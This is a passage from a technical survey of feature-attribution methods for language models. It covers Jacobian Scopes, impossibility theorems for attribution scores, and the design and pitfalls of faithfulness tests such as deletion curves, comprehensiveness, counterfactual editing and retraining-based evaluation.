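This bound compares the approximation with full HETA, not with the measured effect of a word, so it doesn't show whether either is faithful. The bound is also loose. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the smallest probability is at most 1/50,000, so the third term multiplies any change in the predictions by at least $50{,}000\,\gamma$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is too small, because the sum of absolute values covers a token's $d$ rows and $Td$ columns of the Hessian, where $T$ is the number of tokens. The general factor is $d\sqrt{T}$.

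### Explaining the whole distribution

*Jacobian Scopes* keeps the gradient norm but changes what it explains. Just before a language model computes its logits, it has a final list of numbers $y$, and the logits are $Wy$ for a fixed matrix $W$. The Jacobian $J_t$ contains the slope of every number in $y$ with respect to every number in the embedding of token $t$. Computing all of it would take thousands of backward passes, so the method picks one direction $v$ and computes

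$$\text{influence}_t = \|v^{\top} J_t\|,$$

which takes a single backward pass. On one graphics card, this took 0.027 seconds for a short translation prompt, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

The three scopes use different directions:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of $W$ for a chosen token, which makes the influence equal to the gradient norm of that token's logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the model's probabilities most.
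- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of $y$ itself, and so measures the effect on its length. Making $y$ longer multiplies all the logits by the same factor and makes the model more confident. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give "barking" a probability of 0.84, and making $y$ 50% longer raises this to 0.94.

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope don't require a target token, which is useful when many continuations would be acceptable. For example, when LLaMA-3.2 3B translated a difficult phrase from Dante's *Inferno*, its probability was spread over several possible wordings, so explaining just one would have been arbitrary.

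It might seem simpler to use the gradient of the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions. But this gradient is always 0. If a small perturbation changes the probability of token $v$ by $\delta p_v$, then to first order

$$\text{KL} \approx -\sum_v p_v \cdot \frac{\delta p_v}{p_v} = -\sum_v \delta p_v = 0,$$

because probabilities always add up to 1, so any increases and decreases cancel. The divergence is also at its minimum when nothing has changed, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. For example, changing two probabilities from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.49 gives a divergence of 0.0002. Doubling the shift to 0.52 and 0.48 gives 0.0008, four times as much. The divergence therefore grows with the square of the change, and the leading term is

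$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} J_t^{\top} F J_t\, \delta, \qquad F = W^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)W,$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the embedding. $F$ is called the Fisher information matrix, and it can be computed from the model's probabilities without another pass through the network.

This second-order formula needs only first derivatives of the network. The terms with the network's second derivatives vanish because they are multiplied by the gradient of the divergence, which is 0. Fisher Scope simplifies further by keeping only the most sensitive direction of $F$. On 1,000 story passages, that direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, and the top ten directions for about 65%.

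All three scopes describe the effect of a tiny input change in the direction that changes the output most. The scores are unsigned, and choosing a more informative output doesn't make them more accurate for a change as large as replacing a word.

### Two meanings of "causal"

*Jacobian Scopes* calls its scores causal, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that gradients do not capture causal influence, but they use "causal" in different senses.

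In *Jacobian Scopes*, a causal attribution describes the effect of slightly perturbing an embedding in one prompt. The paper calls this "linearized causality" and acknowledges that the method is closer to Integrated Gradients than to methods that intervene explicitly.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept that a gradient is the limit of an individual causal effect, but they object that it can be 0 in a flat region even though the input matters, a problem called saturation, and that it depends on the values of the other inputs. They use "causal influence" to mean an average effect over those values.

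Their example is $f = x_1 x_2$ at (5, 1000), where the gradient is 1,000 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$. The gradient therefore ranks $x_1$ first, but they say that $x_2$ contributes more. This is true of the inputs' average effects under suitable assumptions. If both inputs average 10 and vary independently, setting $x_2$ to 1,000 raises the average output by 9,900, and setting $x_1$ to 5 lowers it by 50. But at (5, 1000), raising $x_1$ by 1 adds 1,000 to the output, and raising $x_2$ by 1 adds only 5. Setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 5,000, which is also the value of gradient times input for each. All of these changes in output are causal effects, but they result from different interventions.

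They make a similar complaint about Integrated Gradients, that an input's attribution can change when its value does not. For the product of two inputs, with a baseline of (2, 2), the method gives the first input about 3.5 at (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100). But a method for explaining individual outputs should give different attributions here, because raising the first input from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the product when the second input is 5, and 100 when it is 100.

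The objection about other inputs has little force when explaining one output of a language model, because the rest of the prompt is part of the situation being explained, and a replacement effect also holds it fixed. The objection about flat regions is much more serious, because replacing a word is never an infinitesimal change. A gradient gives the causal effect of replacing a word only if the score is close to linear between the embeddings of the original word and its replacement.

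## What can attribution scores provably fail to reveal?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if we know only that a model belongs to a flexible class such as neural networks, scores from a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are no more reliable than guessing for inferring how the output responds to changes near the actual input. We therefore can't safely conclude from a positive score that more of a feature would raise the output further, or from a score of zero that the model ignores the feature.

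### Two models with the same attribution

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(t) = t, \qquad g(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & t \le 0.5,\\ 2 - t & t > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The second function rises to 1.5 at $t = 0.5$ and then falls with slope −1, so $g(1) = 1$.

| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score at the input, 1 | 1 | 1 |
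| Attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Score after a small increase, to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Integrated Gradients gives $g$ an attribution of 1 because $g$ has slope 3 over half the path and −1 over the other half. The Shapley value is also 1, since a lone feature gets the whole change from the baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that if a model depends on only one feature, any method that is complete and gives irrelevant features zero must give that feature the model's score at the input minus its score at the baseline.

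The attribution correctly gives the effect of removing the feature, because returning it to its baseline lowers both scores by 1. But it doesn't show whether a small increase would raise or lower the score. Models can also behave identically near the input but have different attributions. If $h(t) = 2 - 3t$ up to $t = 0.5$ and $h(t) = t$ after that, $h$ matches $f$ around the input, but its attribution is $1 - 2 = -1$.

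### The exact statement

The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. The baseline for completeness can be one input or an average over many. Linearity here means that if a score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ gets the attribution it would get from $f_j$ alone.

The baseline must also have some weight outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with linear pieces elsewhere. Networks of moderate size that use the common activation function $\max(0, z)$ can do this.

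Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ and the other features stay fixed. For example, the score might rise or fall. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ and $\mathcal{F}_1$ be the sets of models in the class with each behaviour. A test $T$ takes the attributions $\Phi(f)$ and returns the probability of answering "behaviour 1". Its specificity and sensitivity are its chances of answering correctly for the least favourable model in each set:

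$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - T(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} T(\Phi(f)).$$

The theorem states that every possible test satisfies

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1.$$

The sensitivity and specificity of a perfect test add up to 2. Someone who never looks at the model and answers "behaviour 1" with probability $\tau$ gets a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1 - \tau$, which add up to 1.

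To prove this, we build two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions. Within 0.25 of the input, $t = 1$, one model's score is $t$ and the other's is $2 - t$. From $t = 0.75$ back to the baseline, each score follows a straight line that ends at 1. Both scores are then 1 at the baseline and at the input, so both attributions are 0, although one score is rising at the input and the other is falling. We could produce any other attribution by changing the slopes of the straight lines.

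For a model with many features, we add up one-feature functions of this kind. Linearity lets us treat each function separately, and completeness determines its attribution. The test receives the same attributions from both models, so it must return the same probability $c$ for both. Its specificity is then at most $1 - c$ and its sensitivity at most $c$.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results. The theorem shows that this inference needs further support.

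### How often does the inference fail?

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, so it doesn't imply that attributions are useless for a typical one. But Bilodeau and colleagues also find frequent errors in a simple family of models, $at^n - t$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. Take $n = 2$, an input of 1, and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The attribution is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope at the input is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. Across the family, under similar conditions on the baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

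They then tested real networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and chose 20 test examples. To find the true local behaviour, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network on 20 altered copies. They asked whether raising a feature gave a higher output than lowering it, which matters to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They also asked whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which could reveal that a medical model relies on a watermark in an X-ray.

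Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values, performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, plain gradients and two methods that summarise the model's behaviour around the input sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to chance. The researchers suspect that the tabular networks were simpler, which would make their gradients a better guide to the effect of larger input changes.

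These experiments support the theorem's practical relevance for questions about small changes. They don't test removal, which Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are better suited to, and none of the networks was a language model.

### What this means for words

The theorem extends to groups of features, so it can cover all the numbers in a token's embedding. But few users need to know the effect of a change too small to produce another word.

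Attribution scores may not show what would happen with a different word, which is more useful to know. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, and a token position has tens of thousands. If "dog" has an attribution of 1 against a blank baseline, the model's output score could still be higher or lower with "cat".

Directly measuring the effect of removing a feature doesn't avoid this problem. In the models used for the proof, the features don't interact, so replacing one feature with its baseline value changes the score by exactly its attribution. The two models would therefore also get identical leave-one-out scores. A causal measurement is reliable for the intervention the researcher made, but it may not predict the effect of a different one.

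### When a slope is enough

The gradient does distinguish the two models in the first example, since the slope at the input is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues also state that gradients can perfectly separate sensitive models from insensitive ones in a small enough neighbourhood. This needs an extra condition, because their proof chooses the neighbourhood separately for each model. If we fix the neighbourhood first, a model can be flat at the input and still rise steeply elsewhere in the neighbourhood. A single limit on curvature that applies to all the models would rule this out.

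Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible behaviour on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, but they become informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are low. Similarly, Shapley values are informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth.

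A curvature limit also makes complete scores more useful. Suppose a one-feature score has an attribution of 1 between 0 and 1, and its second derivative is never larger than $M$ in size. A Taylor expansion around the input gives

$$f'(1) \ge 1 - \tfrac{M}{2},$$

so the score must be rising at the input if $M$ is less than 2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a general version for smooth models. Any method that is complete and linear and gives irrelevant features zero must agree with the gradient times the distance from the baseline, apart from a remainder due to curvature. With additional assumptions, they can bound that remainder. For a large language model, however, nobody can simply assume that the curvature is low between two words.

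### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first and then run the model on the inputs that the task is about. Suppose we want to know whether a score ever changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when a feature rises by up to $\delta$, and the score can't change faster than $L$ per unit. If it does change by $\varepsilon$ somewhere, it must differ from its original value over a stretch at least $\varepsilon / L$ long. Each randomly chosen test point lands in that stretch with probability at least $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, so $n$ points detect the change with probability at least

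$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

The paper doubles the fraction, which is valid if the peak isn't too close to the end of the range. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 11 runs give a 91% chance of detection and no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to get a chance of detection above 90%.

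Questions about a particular edit to a prompt are much cheaper, because they need only two runs.

### Methods outside the theorem

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, Matryoshka Attribution, which learns an order of importance for a model's internal parts. One reason is that only the order of the scores matters. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the order, so the scores don't have to add up to any particular total.

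This reason is weak by itself. Subtracting the average from a set of Integrated Gradients scores also breaks completeness, but it doesn't change their order, and the two models in the proof would still get identical scores. Arora and colleagues give more weight to their other reason, that their method optimises a loss chosen by the user. Bilodeau and colleagues call for this kind of method, and it is a good answer as long as the loss matches the user's question. A ranking trained to predict the effects of large interventions could still be wrong about small ones.

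Arora and colleagues also cite the theorem when they warn that gradient methods may not optimise what the user cares about. The warning is reasonable, but the theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear. Plain gradients are not complete in general, and in the tabular experiments they sometimes did better than the complete methods.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* also points out that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, where the method isn't complete because switching between experts makes the score jump. But losing completeness by accident gives no reason to expect better information about local behaviour.

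The attributions from that model were still useful for ranking tokens. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of attribution, the ranking did better than random orders for 91% of the generated tokens being explained. When Nguyen started without the tokens and restored them in that order, the figure was 78%. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). Both tests involve removing whole tokens, so good results don't conflict with a theorem about inferring the effects of other changes.

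### Rankings of correlated features

A different impossibility result concerns sets of models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance and ask for three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model's attribution is higher for one feature than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
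- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to attributions adding up to a total.

The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, the set of models contains one that gives the first feature a higher attribution and another that gives the second a higher attribution. A ranking that is both complete and stable must put the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

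The result is most worrying when the two models are equally accurate, though the formal property doesn't require this. Equal accuracy can easily occur when two features play interchangeable roles in the data. If a model relies more on the first feature, swapping its two inputs produces a model that is just as accurate on average but relies more on the second.

When Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast-cancer data, the importance ranking of two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Correlation alone did not make rankings unstable, however. In a loan dataset, the correlated features differed clearly in importance, and their order stayed the same.

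Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on what attribution scores that are both complete and linear can reveal. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe this theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, even though Shapley values have both properties.

The result about rankings doesn't rule out explaining one fixed language model. With only one model, any ranking is stable, and ordering the tokens by their attributions is faithful and, unless there are ties, complete. Caraker and colleagues agree that a single-model ranking isn't wrong about that model, though it may change if the model is retrained. They recommend averaging attributions over many trained models and accepting ties. These averages suit questions about what a training process tends to produce, but explaining a deployed model's output requires the attributions for that model.

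The result matters more if the researcher expects the same explanation to hold after the developer retrains the model. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five random seeds and ranked tokens by the attention they received. Of the neighbouring token pairs, 14.5% switched order at a rate above 10%. When they instead added random noise to the attention weights, this share rose to 88%, but the noise was much larger than the changes made by fine-tuning. They treat both figures as preliminary, since attention weights are not Shapley values and tokens don't form correlated groups as neatly as columns in a table.

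## How are attribution scores tested, and how far can the tests be trusted?

No theorem guarantees that attribution scores are faithful for a particular language model, so researchers have to test them. They rarely know the correct scores, so most tests use the scores to choose which tokens to edit and then check how the output changes. If "dog" has the highest score for "barking", removing "dog" should lower the probability of "barking" more than removing "the" does.

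### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, gives the usual procedure. A deletion test removes pixels a fixed number at a time, highest-scoring first, and reruns the model after each step. The test result is the area under the curve of the model's output against the fraction of pixels removed, and a smaller area is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives the example of an albatross picture for which this area is 0.27, which roughly means that the classifier stops recognizing the albatross after 27% of the pixels are removed. An insertion test starts with all pixels removed and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better.

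For text, suppose we keep "Can you" in the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" and can delete the other four words. An attribution method ranks those four "dog", "from", "stop", "the". The table gives made-up probabilities of "barking" as we delete them in this order and in the reverse order.

| Words deleted | "dog" first | "the" first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
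| 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With $K$ steps and a score of $S_k$ after step $k$, the area is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{S_{k-1} + S_k}{2}.$$

For the method's ranking this is $(0.5 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.05)/4 \approx 0.19$, and for the reverse ranking it is 0.53. Reading the last column from the bottom up gives the method's insertion curve, because the words are restored in the order "dog", "from", "stop", "the", so the insertion area is also 0.53. Deletion tests whether the top words are necessary for the output, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient.

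Long inputs need larger steps, so *Tracing the Evidence* divides the tokens into at most 20 groups, ordered by the absolute size of their scores. This order can put a word that strongly opposes the output near the front, although deleting that word should raise the output's score.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, tests a chosen set of words $R$, called a rationale, instead of a whole ranking. It uses two measures:

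$$\text{comprehensiveness} = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = S(x) - S(R).$$

Here $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without the rationale, and $S(R)$ is the score for the rationale alone. According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency, since sufficiency is defined here as a loss. In the example, "dog" alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.5. Adding "from" improves these to 0.7 and 0.2.

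The result depends on how many tokens the rationale contains, so *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) averages over rationales containing 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, then divides this average by the result for random scores. A value above 1 is better than random.

Both measures also depend on how the model handles incomplete text, which makes them easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a procedure that detects edited inputs and treats them differently from complete ones. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's accuracy on complete texts. A high value is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with the value for random scores on the same model.

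### Correlation with measured effects

Another test measures the effect of each token separately and compares the ranking of these effects with the ranking of the attributions. If $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ tokens without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Suppose deleting each word separately gives the ranking "dog", "stop", "from", "the". The attribution method swaps "stop" and "from", so the rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Swapping "dog" and "stop" instead would also give 0.8, though it could be a much worse mistake. Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so in a long prompt it can depend mostly on the order of tokens that hardly matter.

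Some early studies correlated one attribution method with another, such as attention with gradients. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, object that both methods may be unfaithful, so whether they agree proves little. The objection is weaker when attribution scores are compared with a measured effect, as long as it is the effect the user wants to know about.

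### Perturbing tokens in proportion to their scores

Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of the scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 get the same result as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that use the scores themselves. The soft sufficiency test randomly sets some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero, with fewer set to zero for tokens with higher scores.

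Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe a version for text generation in which a token with score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 keeps its whole embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise gets a vector of zeros. The comprehensiveness test reverses this by keeping the embedding with probability $1 - s_i$. Both tests measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move from $p$ to $q$, using the Hellinger distance:

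$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\Big[\sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. If $H_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

Higher values are better for both. Soft-NS is the soft version of sufficiency and Soft-NC is the soft version of comprehensiveness.

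These formulas have a serious flaw: they can give high scores to a method that doesn't distinguish any token from another. If a method gives every token a score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text, so $H_{\text{keep}} = 0$ and Soft-NS is 1. The comprehensiveness test removes the whole text, so $H_{\text{remove}} = H_0$ and Soft-NC is also 1.

### Controlling how much text remains

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method has the same average:

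$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the target. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.34. With $\alpha = 1/2$ they become 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The order stays the same. The researchers repeat the test for many values of $\pi$ and report the area under the resulting curve.

They also introduce an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. In each layer of a transformer, attention adds up value vectors $v_i$, which carry information from the tokens, using weights $\lambda_i$. Grad-ELLM multiplies each weighted value vector by the gradient $w$ of the next token's logit with respect to that sum:

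$$\text{score}_i = \max(0,\; \lambda_i\, w \cdot v_i).$$

The method combines scores from several layers. It replaces the usual attention weights with less sharply peaked ones, so many tokens get sizeable scores.

The table gives one set of results for Llama on film reviews. Value Zeroing is a causal method that sets one token's value vectors to zero and measures the effect.

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS, original | Soft-NS, controlled |
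|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.420 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.384 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.398 |

The last two columns have different scales, so only the rankings are comparable. With the control, attention rises from below all three gradient methods to well above them, and Value Zeroing overtakes gradient times input. But random scores still come second. For Mistral, another language model, random scores had the highest controlled Soft-NC averaged over five datasets, at 0.548 against 0.491 for Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral spreads its reliance over many tokens, but they didn't test this explanation. Even with the control, the test may favour evenly spread scores.

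Those results averaged only three random perturbations per setting. Results for Llama 3.1 70B, with 15 perturbations, look more sensible. Random scores came last on controlled Soft-NS, at 0.510, and attention came first, at 0.619. On controlled Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM narrowly beat attention, 0.420 to 0.416, but random scores still beat Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. In their main experiments, Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines by what scored best on these same measures, which gave their method an advantage over the others.

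### Replacing words with fluent text

Even when a test controls the amount of text, the text may be unnatural, so a fall in the score may reflect damaged input rather than the loss of the words. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) addresses this by using a second language model, the editor, to write fluent replacements.

They train the editor on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked. It sees the masked text and its label, such as "positive", and learns to restore the original. The test of an attribution method then works as follows:

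1. The model being explained classifies a text, and the attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour that label over the runner-up.
2. The researchers mask the top 10% of tokens and ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the runner-up label.
3. If the model's answer doesn't change, they mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A better attribution method should need fewer masked tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of the small model Gemma 2B, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one instruction-tuned. The ranges below come from three editors on short film-review sentences.

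| Method | Tokens masked, fine-tuned model | Tokens masked, instruction model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33–36% | 41–42% |
| Erasure (zeroing one token) | 33–37% | 41–42% |
| Gradient times input | 41–42% | 43% |
| KernelSHAP | 44–46% | 44% |
| Integrated Gradients | 44–46% | 44–45% |
| Random | 44–46% | 44–45% |

For the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm and erasure were clearly better than random, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP were not. The Integrated Gradients result is weak evidence against the method, because the researchers used only five points on its path. Differences were much smaller for the instruction model, and on news classification no method consistently beat random. The 50% limit shrinks all these differences, because every text whose label never changed counts as 50%.

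The researchers checked whether the edited texts were natural by measuring how probable they were under the model. They called a text out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. When tokens were chosen by the gradient norm, 95% of texts with mask tokens and 20% of texts with deleted tokens were out of distribution for the instruction model, compared with only 1% to 8% of the editors' texts. Tests with the three editors also largely identified the same attribution methods as best for this model, whereas the other ways of replacing tokens gave inconsistent rankings.

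For the fine-tuned model, almost no edited text counted as out of distribution, whichever replacement was used. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to damaged text. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning made the model's probabilities a poor way to detect damage.

With fluent replacement, the result depends on the editor. An editor that targets words the classifier is overly sensitive to can change the label without changing the meaning. The method also needs a clear alternative label, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested it only on classification.

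### Comparing against random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, don't look for a single correct replacement. They repeat each test with two kinds of edit and compare every result with random sets of words of the same size. For each set of words, they calculate the share of the original prediction that survives when only those words are left untouched:

$$\frac{S(\text{edited text}) - S(\text{empty text})}{S(\text{full text}) - S(\text{empty text})}.$$

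The main measure, the win rate, is the percentage of random sets of words that preserve less of the signal than the rationale does. For example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the rationale. Deleting the other words gives a probability of 0.72, so the rationale preserves $0.22/0.28 = 79\%$ of the signal, for a win rate of 92%. Replacing the other words with words from unrelated texts gives "gorgeous a seductive an" and a probability of 0.61, so the rationale preserves only 39% of the signal and its win rate falls to 68%.

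Across seven models and four English tasks, the choice between deleting and replacing words sometimes reversed the conclusion. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence followed from another, attention scores beat randomly chosen words 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with replacement. Agreement between the two edits is therefore better evidence than a high result from either one alone. But edited text such as "gorgeous a seductive an" is unnatural, so both edits could be wrong in the same way.

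In the deletion test, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than choosing words at random. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence. Some of these results, such as 49.4% and 49.6%, are too close to 50% to mean much, but others were as low as 29.5%. Many would have seemed to work without the random comparison, because removing almost any words harms a prediction.

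### Earlier answers: retraining and maskable models

Before these tests for text generators, researchers working on classifiers tried to adapt the model to the damaged text by retraining it. Recursive ROAR, which Madsen and colleagues proposed in 2021, masks the top-ranked tokens throughout a dataset, retrains the model, recomputes the attributions and repeats. If the attributions are faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when random tokens are masked. Recomputing matters because the retrained model may rely on different tokens. If a text contains both "great" and "liked", for example, the model can rely on "liked" once "great" is masked, and a faithful method should then rank "liked" first.

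Each result is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, as a percentage of the same area for an ideal ranking. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient but was not reliably better. For the classifier RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients scored 35% on film reviews and the plain gradient scored 25%, but on a set of story puzzles the scores were −28% and 34%.

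Retraining has two drawbacks. It tests a series of new models instead of the one in use, and the masks can reveal the correct label. For example, if the method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive. The retrained model can learn this, which makes the attributions look less faithful than they are.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoided repeated retraining by fine-tuning one model to handle masked tokens. They left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. Accuracy on unmasked texts didn't fall, and in most cases a statistical test found no sign that the masked texts were out of distribution.

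On short film-review sentences, the area between the random curve and the method's curve was 12 for the plain gradient norm, 32 for Integrated Gradients and 52 for leave-one-out. Much of the advantage of Integrated Gradients over the gradient norm came from its signs, which distinguish words that support the label from words that oppose it. Without them, its area fell to 14. On one of the story-puzzle datasets, signed Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out both scored 40.

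A maskable model solves the problem only for someone willing to deploy it. Basu and Chakraborty make this point about a similar method. Fine-tuning on damaged inputs tests how faithful the explanation would be if the model understood such inputs, but an auditor needs to know how faithful it is to the model in use.

### When the test resembles the method

Leave-one-out did well on the maskable model partly because the test also masks tokens, and Madsen and colleagues call this result expected. Because of this built-in advantage, the method's success is weak evidence that masking is the right standard. Their most successful method on the film-review sentences, with an area of 56, was a beam search that looked directly for the masking order that would do best on the test.

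The advantage isn't a guarantee, because leave-one-out tests tokens separately and a deletion curve removes them together. Suppose a prompt mentions a meeting's date twice and has one other relevant word, with

$$S = 0.9\,\min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) + 0.1\,x_3.$$

Leave-one-out ranks the third word first, since deleting either mention alone has no effect. Its deletion curve is 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0, with an area of 0.77. Deleting the two mentions first gives 1, 1, 0.1, 0 and an area of 0.53. A lower area is better, so leave-one-out scores worse over the whole curve even though its first deletion causes the largest drop of any single deletion.

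Huang and Chan note that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit for deletion tests based on changes in probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing a token. Their own deletion test weakens this advantage because it counts how often the predicted label changes. Value Zeroing still had the best average deletion result for Llama, although it came last on the original Soft-NS test. For Mistral, attention did better than Value Zeroing on deletion.

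Some circularity is harmless. If a user wants to know what happens when a sentence is deleted, deleting it is the correct test, and a method that measures deletion effects should score well. It is a mistake, however, to treat that success as evidence about the effects of replacing a word or making it slightly more prominent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful only for a stated family of interventions, whose effects they must predict to within a stated tolerance. The interventions must also be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked text in training.

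### Testing the same question

In text generation, the test must also hold fixed whatever the attribution held fixed. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* asks researchers to state what they are explaining and what they hold fixed. It says the test should change only the tokens that could receive attribution, then recompute the same score. If the attribution explains an existing answer, the test should score that answer again after each deletion rather than let the model write a new one, which would test a different question.

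Huang and Chan show that a similar choice arises inside the network, where attention can be recomputed for the edited text or held at its original weights. They ran their tests both ways. The fixed version measures the effect of the information that tokens carry, without changes in attention. Gradient times input and plain gradients did well on Soft-NS in this version, but no method clearly led on Soft-NC. A user who plans to edit the prompt needs the recomputed version, because edits also change the attention weights.

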